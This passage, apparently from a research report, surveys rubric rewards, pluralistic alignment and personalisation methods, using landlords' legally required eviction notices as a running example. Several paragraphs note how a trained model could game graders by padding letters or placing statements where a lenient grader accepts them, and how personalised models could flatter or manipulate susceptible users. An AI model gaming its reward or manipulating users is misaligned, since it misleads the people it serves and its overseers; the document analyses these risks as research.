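With the single prompt's detection and false-alarm rates from the clinical notes, the complete letter scores higher only if the bonus exceeds 3.3 points. With the pipeline's rates, the bonus must exceed 4.6 points. A larger bonus could make up for a grader's random mistakes, but not for consistent ones. If a grader always accepts the statement in the wrong place, a model can earn the full bonus by putting it there.

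How the items are combined also matters. In a weighted sum of 40 equal items, omitting an official form lowers the reward by 2.5% of the maximum, and satisfying two more style items more than offsets that. Using Narayanan and Singh's worst-defect grading rule as the reward would prevent this, because a letter would score zero unless it contained every essential element. But if a model included each of five essential elements half the time, independently, only about 3% of its letters would receive any reward, so it would learn slowly. A developer could start with partial credit and introduce the stricter rule once most letters contained most of the elements.

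Written criteria make grading more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much each clinical fact mattered, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, although the second test also used different models and facts. Consistent graders can still be too generous, as GPT-4o was in the Polish exam described earlier. A model trained on generous grades could learn to cite laws that only sound relevant.

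Padding is another risk, because false or useless additions do not lower a score that only counts required elements. The clinical pipeline's average coverage score reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. A chatbot could earn every point by pasting the required statements of several states into one notice, which would confuse the tenant and might create new defects. The reward therefore needs penalties for wrong or irrelevant content, or a second judge that looks only for such content.

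A model can also learn the particular examples in a rubric dataset instead of the general skill. When GEPA rewrote the prompt for the pipeline's fact checker, paired discrimination rose by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose which prompts to keep. On 47 new consultations, the rewritten prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original. GEPA changes the prompt, not the model's parameters, but testing on unseen cases would be sensible for rubric training too. For legal letters, those cases should include kinds of notice that the training rubrics did not cover.

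An incomplete rubric may do more harm than a vague one. An element missing from the rubric earns nothing, and if the developer also rewards brevity, training will tend to make the model omit it. Experts can reduce this risk, but if a lawyer charging $200 an hour needs four hours to write and check one list, lists for 30 kinds of notice in 50 states would cost $1.2 million. Somebody would also have to update them whenever a statute or an official form changed. A language model could draft the lists from the statutes much more cheaply, but the lawyer reviewing them would have to notice what each list left out.

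## Training for more than the average user

A developer can keep learning from raters instead of writing checklists, but change how training handles their disagreements. Researchers call this approach pluralistic alignment. It aims to make models serve people with different preferences and values without treating them as one average user.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model faithfully follows a perspective or attribute that someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Each form would treat a landlord's request for a letter about unpaid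 rent differently:

| Form | What the model writes | Who gets a legally complete letter |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A friendly letter and a formal notice, with an explanation of when each applies | Everyone, if the valid notice counts as a reasonable answer |
| Steerable | A formal notice, if the request specifies one | Users who know to ask |
| Distributional | The short letter nine times in ten, if 90% of people prefer it | One user in ten, at random |

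Only the Overton form could help a landlord who does not know that formal notices exist, because it shows him a formal notice without his asking for one. But somebody has to define the set of reasonable answers, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge is hard. They also suspect that RLHF discourages this form because people prefer assertive answers. They recommend the distributional form mainly for simulating or studying populations, and advise against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

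Ordinary post-training seems to make the distribution of models' answers less like the distribution of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared the two on an international opinion survey, using a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The distance between Gemma 7B, a small Google model, and American respondents rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after. The distance also grew in nearly all their other comparisons.

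In 2024, researchers reported knowing of no training method designed to match a population's distribution, but that has since changed. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, of which 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to test against. Some works covered several such combinations, giving a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. One of the four Overton entries, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their outputs.

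The review covers research on whole populations, countries or demographic subgroups, so most of this research concerns minorities of people rather than rare tasks. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose the same option. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

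### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward model with one for each group of raters. Nobody has to label the groups in advance, although the developer must choose how many there are. The procedure starts with several reward models and repeats two steps until the groups settle:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that rater's choices.
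2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own raters.

With $r_u$ as the reward model for group $u$, the policy then maximises

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)\Big]$$

Training finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. It then repeats the process, because another group may now have the lowest average. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

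The researchers tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different preferences. They first varied the ratio of the groups and measured how often a single reward model picked the answer each group preferred. They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer.

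| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

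Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the single reward model did worse than chance for the minority, and policies trained on it served the minority worse than no training. MaxMin looks much better, but it was apparently trained on an even split, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the second group gained 8 points. In two other pairs of groups, the second group gained 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a single reward model fails minorities than that MaxMin corrects this, particularly for minorities as small as one rater in eleven.

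### When a tiny group decides for everyone

In the earlier two-letter example, 90% of users prefer the short letter by 1 unit of utility and 10% prefer the complete one by 12. These differences aren't enough for max-min, which compares how well off the groups are. Pairwise comparisons don't show how well off each group is, because adding any constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged.

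If each group gets nothing from the letter it likes less, and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then a model that writes the complete letter with probability $q$ gives the majority a utility of $1-q$ and the minority $12q$. Max-min training maximises the lower of the two, which is highest when they are equal, at $q = 1/13$. The model therefore writes the complete letter only about 8% of the time, although always writing it would give the highest average utility.

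Now suppose the minority gains nothing from the complete letter and loses 12 units from the short one, because a void notice harms them. The minority is worse off than the majority whenever the model writes any short letters, so the max-min policy is to always write the complete one. The raters would make the same choices in both cases.

| Minority's share of users | Minority's utility from the short and complete letters | Average utility favours | Complete letters under max-min |
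|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 and 12 | complete | 8% |
| 10% | −12 and 0 | complete | 100% |
| 0.01% | −12 and 0 | short | 100% |

In the last row, 9,999 people each lose 1 unit to save one person 12, because max-min ignores the size of a group. That person may not have a real need. A cluster can consist of a few careless raters whose reward model mostly fits noise. If that model happens to score every ordinary letter very low, training will keep favouring that cluster and make the letters worse for everyone else.

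A developer can choose something between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions for $n$ people with positive utilities $j_1, \dots, j_n$:

$$w_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, the worst-off person counts for more, and in the limit only that person counts. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the product of the utilities, raised to the power $1/n$. In the table's first row, the share of complete letters falls from 100% at $\alpha = 0$ to 13% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. More concern for the worst off can therefore mean fewer complete letters, if the people who need them appear from their scores to be doing well already.

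### Protecting a kind of task

The groups need not be groups of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, point out that their method also works for tasks or topics, as long as the developer labels them. It builds on direct preference optimisation, the shortcut that skips the reward model, and minimises

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

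Here $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ is the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers that raters chose. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group in proportion to the loss, and adjusts the model more strongly for groups with high weights. It also corrects for group size, so legal letters can count as much as any other group even if they make up only 1% of the data.

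Ramesh and colleagues tested the method by training Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The resulting model predicted answers from the worst-served country better than an ordinarily trained model did, and the gap between countries was smaller. However, answering multiple-choice opinion questions is very different from legal drafting. The researchers say the method brings little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They also acknowledge that it may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance, and they offer a setting for balancing worst-case and average performance.

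Noise in the ratings is also a problem. If a group's raters choose at random, no model can bring the group's average loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a group whose raters agree 95% of the time, the loss could reach 0.20. Once the random group is at 0.69 and has the highest loss, lowering any other group's loss does not improve the objective.

### Learning from contests between answers

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the procedure for Nash learning. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt with two answers and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The policy they look for is

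$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent. Training approximates it by having the current model and an opponent each write an answer. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely the current model's answer is to win. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model from before training.

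Munos and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three answers, A, B and C, and three types of people. The first type prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, ordinary RLHF always gives A, while Nash learning gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A tiny change in the population can make RLHF always give B instead, but it changes the Nash shares only slightly.

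That benefit comes from the cycle, in which every answer loses to another. The short and complete letters form no cycle, and the short one wins 66% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always writes it, apart from the effect of any regularisation towards the starting model. Nash learning has the best guarantee on average utility, as described earlier, but when there are only two letters it chooses the one that wins most comparisons.

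A follow-up, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), presents a way to do this without retraining. The model samples $N$ answers to a prompt, a preference model compares them in pairs, and an algorithm computes the best mixture of them. Sixteen answers require 120 comparisons. The result will lack the required legal statement if none of the sixteen answers contains it.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

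Developers can also intervene earlier, when they decide whose judgments to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dataset in which an AI model has guessed each person's preferences from a short profile. The guesses are better for some people than for others, and the developer can afford to replace only some guesses with real answers.

Let $U_i(S)$ measure how accurately the data represent person $i$ after the developer has bought the set of answers $S$. It equals 1 when every label is certain and right. The aim is to choose the set that maximises

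$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ lets the developer favour a chosen group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When $\rho = 1$ and the weights are equal, only the average matters. Lower values of $\rho$ favour people the data represent badly. With the researchers' settings of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an equal improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone at 0.77 as for someone at 0.87. Stronger AI models estimate where the original guesses are wrong, and the method buys answers one at a time, choosing the one with the largest estimated gain at each step.

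These results are for one of four main datasets, when the developer could buy 20% of the answers. The designated group was a random tenth of the people.

| Answers bought | Average accuracy | Worst-represented 10% | Designated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| By welfare gain, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| By welfare gain, favouring designated and badly represented people | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

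Favouring one group leaves less feedback for the others. In the last row, the worst-represented people do slightly worse than under equal weights, even though $\rho$ was set to help them. Doubling the designated group's weight, with no adjustment for the badly represented, gave that group more than a third of the feedback budget, though it made up only a tenth of the people.

The priorities mattered much less after training. When Ding and colleagues compared four sets of priorities on two datasets, no measure of the trained model varied by more than 0.13 points for the people in the training data. Finding the wrong guesses helped more than choosing whose to correct first. With the settings in the last row, the trained models recovered 75–86% of the average benefit of having every real answer, against 50–59% for an existing selection method. The "real" answers were synthetic labels, so the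 method still needs testing with people.

### Preferences, roles or minimum standards

These methods combine preferences differently, and some researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, when they choose raters, the form of feedback and the rule for combining it. Developers have to choose some rule, but they can be open about their choice, which can change the result. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count puts C first, ranked pairs puts B first, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first.

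*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) presents a working design in which a language model drafts several answers, a jury of reward models fitted to individual people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting because adding near-copies of an answer does not change the result, whereas it can under a Borda count. Outsiders could inspect the votes and dispute the rule, which they cannot do when a single reward model has blended everyone's judgments.

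Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that input from diverse people makes a group less likely to miss something important. For legal letters, this is true of the group's discussion but not necessarily of its vote. The only housing lawyer on a jury of twelve would notice the missing statement but still be outvoted eleven to one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against using preferences as the target of alignment. They say that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context, so their total may not reflect anyone's welfare or what is acceptable. They add that current methods confuse a judgment about whether an answer meets a particular norm with an overall preference for that answer. They propose training each system to meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant,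 and having everyone affected help set those standards.

For eviction notices, a rater would then judge whether a letter meets the standard for a competent notice rather than which letter is nicer. Tenants would have a say as well as landlords, which is an advantage over collecting users' ratings because the tenant who receives a void notice is not the chatbot's user. In practice, though, raters who don't know the statute could no more apply the standard than express an informed preference.

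Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would not leave the most basic standards to negotiation, because the parties may hold values that the standards ought to exclude. They want developers to maximise competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they would allow pluralism in language, tone and legitimate trade-offs. They would judge competence by results chosen in advance, not by raters' satisfaction, because non-experts reward "the polished legal answer" that merely sounds right. On this view, a landlord's notice that a court rejects has failed, even if many landlords liked it.

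A fixed floor raises the question of who sets it. Kazeev and Phan accept that choosing which result to measure can be a value judgment, and they discuss the objection that their floor carries cultural assumptions. Both problems are serious for political or moral questions, but much smaller for a Massachusetts notice to quit, because the state has already decided what it must contain. For legal letters, it is probably most sensible to take the required elements from the law and let users' preferences determine the tone, the length and whatever else the law leaves open.

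### When nobody objects

Because MaxMin can let a tiny group of raters determine the model's answer, a few informed raters can protect many uninformed users. Suppose 10% of raters notice that the short letter lacks a required statement. In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF leads the model to write the complete letter only 3% of the time. MaxMin could place those raters in their own cluster. If their reward model heavily penalised a void letter, the policy would write the complete letter for everyone, including tenants who would never have noticed that the statement was missing.

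The algorithm first has to identify such raters. If they choose the complete letter 95% of the time and other raters choose it 27% of the time, as before, five comparisons of letters per rater would be enough to classify about 98% of each group correctly. But if one comparison in a thousand concerns a statutory notice, a rater would have to judge about 5,000 pairs to see five such comparisons. A developer could deliberately collect more comparisons of notices, but only after suspecting a problem with the notices.

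If no rater notices the error, MaxMin fails like the voting rules discussed earlier, because it can group raters only by their taste in tone or length. Group-robust training may make things worse. If a developer gives extra weight to letters judged by tenants, the model learns to predict the tenants' choices more accurately, and those choices favour the void letter.

Buying better feedback has the same weakness. A stronger model trained on the statute might give a different prediction from the original guess about which letter a tenant prefers, and the selection method would then involve buying the tenant's own answer. She would choose the short letter 73% of the time, and the dataset would list that choice as correct.

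Overton pluralism could avoid the problem by showing people a letter they had not thought to ask for, but only if someone had listed that letter as a reasonable answer. Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage as the share of human-supported answers that a model presents. If nobody in the reference group proposed the valid notice, a model can score 100% without writing it. They conclude that no training method can recover options that nobody elicited. Pluralistic training can give more influence to a landlord who dislikes the standard letter, but it gets no signal that a letter is void from a landlord who is happy with it.

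## Adapting answers to the person and the task

Pluralistic training usually produces one model that gives the same treatment to everyone who types the same request. Personalisation removes that limit by giving the model information about the person asking. In the earlier two-letter example, always writing the short letter was worth an average of 0.9 units per user, and always writing the complete one 1.2. Giving each group the letter it prefers would be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 12 = 2.1$ units. For this to work, the system must find out which group a user belongs to, and the users who need the complete letter must also prefer it.

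### Inferring a hidden type from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one group of users who prefer detailed answers and another who prefer concise ones. An ordinary reward model averages the two preferences. The paper's method, variational preference learning, uses a list of numbers, $z$, to represent whatever distinguishes one user from another. An encoder reads several comparisons between answers made by the same person and outputs a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model then scores each answer using a value drawn from that distribution.

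Training adjusts both parts to predict the person's other choices, while a penalty keeps the distribution close to a common starting point unless the choices justify moving it. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but doesn't have to name the types of user in advance. A new user might answer two to eight survey questions.

The learned scores can have very different scales for different users, because comparisons only provide information about differences between scores. In some of their simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each user's score for an option with a one-person Borda count, which is the option's average predicted chance of beating the alternatives for that user.

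The researchers also simulated two chatbot users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. A personalised reward model based on Llama 2 7B predicted their choices with 76% accuracy, compared with 47% for ordinary training and 50% for distributional preference learning. With four simulated users and the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy was 61%, compared with 53% for ordinary training. These tests favoured personalisation because they excluded comparisons on which all users agreed.

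Personalised RLHF, which Li and colleagues propose, adapts the language model directly. It learns an embedding for each known user, a set of numbers that it places before the prompt as if they were extra words. In one version, the embedding is the sum of a part shared by all users and a personal offset. The researchers tested this on ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, after relabelling the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing at all for the three. The method worked as intended, because an empty summary is the best answer if shorter is always better. But a learned preference for brevity can evidently remove all the content if the reward sets no minimum length.

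### Shared components with personal weights

Factorised methods write each user's reward as a weighted sum of components that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

The system learns the components $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ from many people, so it has only a few weights to estimate for a new user $u$. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of components. In a made-up example with these two, Anna's weights are 1 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality, and Ben's are the reverse:

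| Letter | Conciseness | Formality | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly note | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Valid formal notice | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal notice without the required sentence | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Anna picks the friendly note over the valid notice 83% of the time, and Ben picks the notice 83% of the time. If 90% of users are like Anna and 10% are like Ben, the system starts with a 10% probability that a new user is like Ben. That probability rises to 35% if the user picks the notice over the note, to 73% after a second such choice, and to 93% after a third. A few comparisons are therefore enough to identify a user's type when users fall into clear types.

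Personal weights do not help with the last letter in the table. It is slightly shorter than the valid notice and just as formal, so it scores higher for both Anna and Ben. Only someone who preferred longer letters would get the valid notice, and that person would also get padding. A component for legal validity would solve this, but the system learns its components from people's choices, and it cannot learn this one from people who overlook the missing sentence.

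*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a factorised method with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system used the first 15 comparisons to estimate the weights. The other 15 paired GPT-4o's default answer with a personalised version, which the volunteers chose 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In a separate test, 15 questions, each chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights, worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

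With simulated users, the factorised method and variational preference learning did about equally well after five comparisons. After 20, the factorised method's answers beat the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for variational preference learning.

### How well this works for real people

A newer test on real people's choices is much less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part, then sets the personal part to zero to measure how much accuracy the model loses.

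Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared part alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points, even for people whose choices it had never seen. For new users with five comparisons each, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They also found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM, a dataset of choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries.

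The method could find personal preferences when they were strong enough. After the researchers planted two opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that real users may have weaker preferences, or ones that the method cannot represent.

Their result casts some doubt on the 67% from the volunteers. That test compared personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default, so the volunteers may have preferred them partly for changes that most people would like. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to another volunteer would have shown how much the tailoring itself mattered.

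Li and colleagues reported that, on PRISM, their personalised models beat an ordinarily trained model, which also had users' written descriptions of themselves, on 62–66% of 76 test prompts. But ties counted as wins for both sides, and GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each user, which is an easier test than predicting what the real person chose.

Software errors can also make personalisation look better than it is. Eldagla and colleagues found that, in the published code for an earlier factorised method, rejected answers contained stray brackets and quotation marks that preferred answers did not. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. When they fixed the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

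*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user who asked it wanted from the answer. For each question, a model wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them, and human annotators rated both highly for general quality. The reward model has to identify the answer that meets the criteria.

| Reward model | Information about the user | Accuracy across three subject areas |
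|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning (8 billion parameters) | none | 58–67% |
| PAL, another personalised method (8 billion parameters) | none | 49–51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 72–76% |

The evaluation puts the personalised methods at a disadvantage, since they normally need several comparisons per user. Gemini 3 Flash could do fairly well without information about the user because many personal criteria overlap with what most people want.

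Ma and colleagues also gave reward models the user's past questions. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy, but when another model first turned it into a list of likely criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the score without any history. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the reward models were given the user's true criteria.

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Jia-Nan Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method raised accuracy by an average of 17.06% across four benchmarks and remained robust with little data on each user. But most evaluations of personalisation have used synthetic data, as Zhang, Liu and August point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*.

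### Memory, instructions and styles

The personalisation that users of chat products can see is simpler, and mostly consists of text that the model reads along with the request:

- Custom instructions are standing wishes that the user writes once.
- Memory consists of details that the system saves from earlier conversations.
- A selectable style is a ready-made instruction, for example to be concise.
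- A system prompt is an instruction that a company writes for all users of its service, such as the one behind the San Bernardino interview assistant described earlier.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan note in *When to Ask a Question* that chatbot providers have begun to save user data or connect to outside sources because a model otherwise knows little about what a user wants.

PRISM's participants wrote custom instructions for a chatbot. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, answers that followed these instructions beat generic ones 61.9% of the time, while answers from the factorised method won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers had added synthetic preferences to the data, so the gap may be smaller for real people. Still, people plausibly leave much out when they describe what they want.

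Training can also make instructions less effective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that post-training towards one perspective narrows a model's default behaviour and makes the model harder to steer towards other perspectives. Custom instructions would then be least effective for the users who need them most, because their wishes differ most from the default.

Memory can fail at several steps. Zhang, Liu and August collected 550 conversations with real people and had human judges assess three of these steps: extracting facts about the user, matching the relevant facts to a new request, and using them in the answer. They found weaknesses in all three. For a legal letter, matching is probably the most dangerous step. A saved note that a landlord likes short emails may be accurate, but it should not affect the content of a notice to quit.

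### Users with no history

Many people write only one notice to quit in their lives, so a system has no earlier notices of theirs to learn from. In personalised RLHF, a new user with no written profile gets only the part of the embedding that all users share. In Li and colleagues' summary experiment, the summaries for such users were similar in length to those from ordinary training. New users in the minority therefore still get the majority's answer.

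Several 2026 papers try to improve the starting point. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, observe that learning one starting point from users with conflicting preferences pulls the model in incompatible directions. They group users whose training updates are compatible and learn a starting point for each group, which can then be adjusted using a few comparisons. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) treats users as arriving one after another with unknown preferences. In its analysis and simulations, learning from earlier users' sessions reduces regret, the total shortfall from the best possible answers.

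The method in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) also relies on patterns shared between users. On a classification benchmark, it reached 80.6% accuracy with one record from a new user's history, compared with 79.3% for a method that trains a separate add-on for each user.

All of this helps a system guess a stranger's taste sooner. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) suggests that the task may be more informative. In its method, a language model reads a description of a choice and estimates how people would trade off the options' features, such as how much they would pay for each one. On most datasets, estimates based only on the description were almost as useful as estimates that also used information about the person. The paper tested choices between options, not legal documents, but the task's advantage over personal information should be at least as large for a notice to quit, because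 the notice's required contents do not depend on who the landlord is.

### Taste and need in a legal letter

Suppose a landlord has used a chatbot for a year to write emails and has always preferred short, friendly ones. In the example with Anna and Ben, three choices of the friendly note raise the system's estimate of the probability that he is like Anna from 90% to 99.9%. When he asks for an eviction notice, the system assigns a higher probability to his preferring a short, friendly one than it would for a stranger. A custom instruction to "keep it brief" could have the same effect. He could get the legally required sentence by asking for it, but he does not know it exists.

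A system that adapts to the task would instead use the state and the reason for the eviction to look up what the notice must contain. His taste could still determine how much the chatbot explains and how it phrases its advice to him.

Experience can affect what kind of help people want without changing what the document needs. In a column for Above the Law, Olga Mack, who runs a legal technology company, describes classroom trials of an AI coach for lawyers. Less experienced users liked checklists and step-by-step prompts, while more experienced users found them constraining and wanted the coach to challenge their assumptions. Mack gives no figures, and the trials concerned learning, not drafting. But a drafting tool could similarly show its checklist to a novice and run it in the background for an expert, and still give both a valid notice.

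Clarifying questions can elicit what a short prompt leaves out, but they take the user's time. Park and colleagues model this trade-off with two groups of users who want opposite things. A user gains one point for each feature of the response that matches their wishes and loses one point for each question they answer.

In a simple case of their model, 90% of users belong to the majority, an answer has six features, and everyone in a group agrees on all of them. If the chatbot asks nothing and gives the majority's answer, the majority gets 6 points and the minority 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, it learns the user's group and everyone gets 5 points. Asking nothing gives the higher average, even though one user in ten gets an answer with every feature wrong. A question raises the average only if the answer has more than ten features.

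The calculation changes when mistakes harm the minority more. In the two-letter example, knowing each user's group raises average utility from 1.2 to 2.1 units. A question that reveals the group is therefore worth asking if it lowers each user's utility by less than 0.9 units, nearly as much as the majority gains from getting a short letter.

Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how many questions a system should ask before guessing the rest of a person's preferences. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility when each question subtracted 0.3 points. As the researchers gave more weight to the worst-off people, the best number rose to nine and then ten.

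Well-chosen questions can help a model fit its answers to the user much better. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) scores answers on a scale from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for one written with the user's full profile. Its method, which chooses each question based on earlier replies, scored 80.8, while a system trained by reinforcement learning scored 68.5.

But questions chosen to learn a user's taste efficiently may never bring up a legal requirement. The methods above select questions whose answers distinguish one user from another. If nearly every landlord overlooks the required sentence, asking landlords to compare notices with and without it reveals little about any of them.

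The chatbot should ask for legally relevant facts that the user knows. A Massachusetts landlord cannot be expected to know which sentence the statute requires in his notice to a tenant, but he can say whether the tenant received a similar notice in the past twelve months.

### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on averaged preferences serves a hypothetical user who may not exist. People with minority tastes in formality, detail and style get answers that don't suit them in any of these respects. Gârbacea thinks personalisation could help these users without making answers worse for the majority.

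Gârbacea considers the objection that most users are already satisfied, and replies that they may not know how much better an answer could have been because they never see the alternative. This is a good reply, but it also applies to personalised systems that learn from satisfaction. For example, a landlord may be pleased with a short notice without having seen how a court would treat it.

Gârbacea thinks engineering can solve the shortage of data on new users, since systems can learn from a few examples and choose their questions well. Eldagla and colleagues found that personalising on five comparisons made predictions worse, which suggests that this view is too optimistic for current methods.

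Privacy is a harder problem. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system can infer someone's health, finances or political views from apparently harmless preferences. Proposed safeguards include collecting less data and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a way to learn common directions of preference from anonymous feedback and then ask a new user a few questions. With legal letters, a landlord's saved conversations may also include details of the debts of a tenant who never agreed to use the chatbot.

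Personalisation could also make flattery more effective. A system that knows a user's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to persuade that person, and Gârbacea warns that it could gradually change the user's preferences to suit its own objectives. She responds that imposing the majority's norms on everyone is also a form of manipulation. That may be so, but an averaged model can target a person's weaknesses only if the conversation reveals them. In the experiments with simulated users described earlier, such clues were enough for a model to learn to treat susceptible users differently, and a stored profile would provide more of them.

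A personal reward model can also reinforce the user's mistakes. A tenant who does not notice that the short letter lacks a required statement will usually prefer it, and more data about her would only make the model predict that preference with higher confidence.

She would also lose the benefit of other people's knowledge. In the earlier example, if 20% of raters notice the gap and everyone shares one reward model, the trained model writes the complete letter 13% of the time. If those raters have their own reward models, they get complete letters, but the tenant's chance of getting one falls to 0.7%.

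Gârbacea would prevent this by limiting what a system may personalise. She would let it adapt tone, length, format and level of explanation, require safeguards for sensitive topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. The required contents of a legal notice fit best in the last category, but a system that learns only from users' preferences would treat the omission of a required sentence as just a difference in length.
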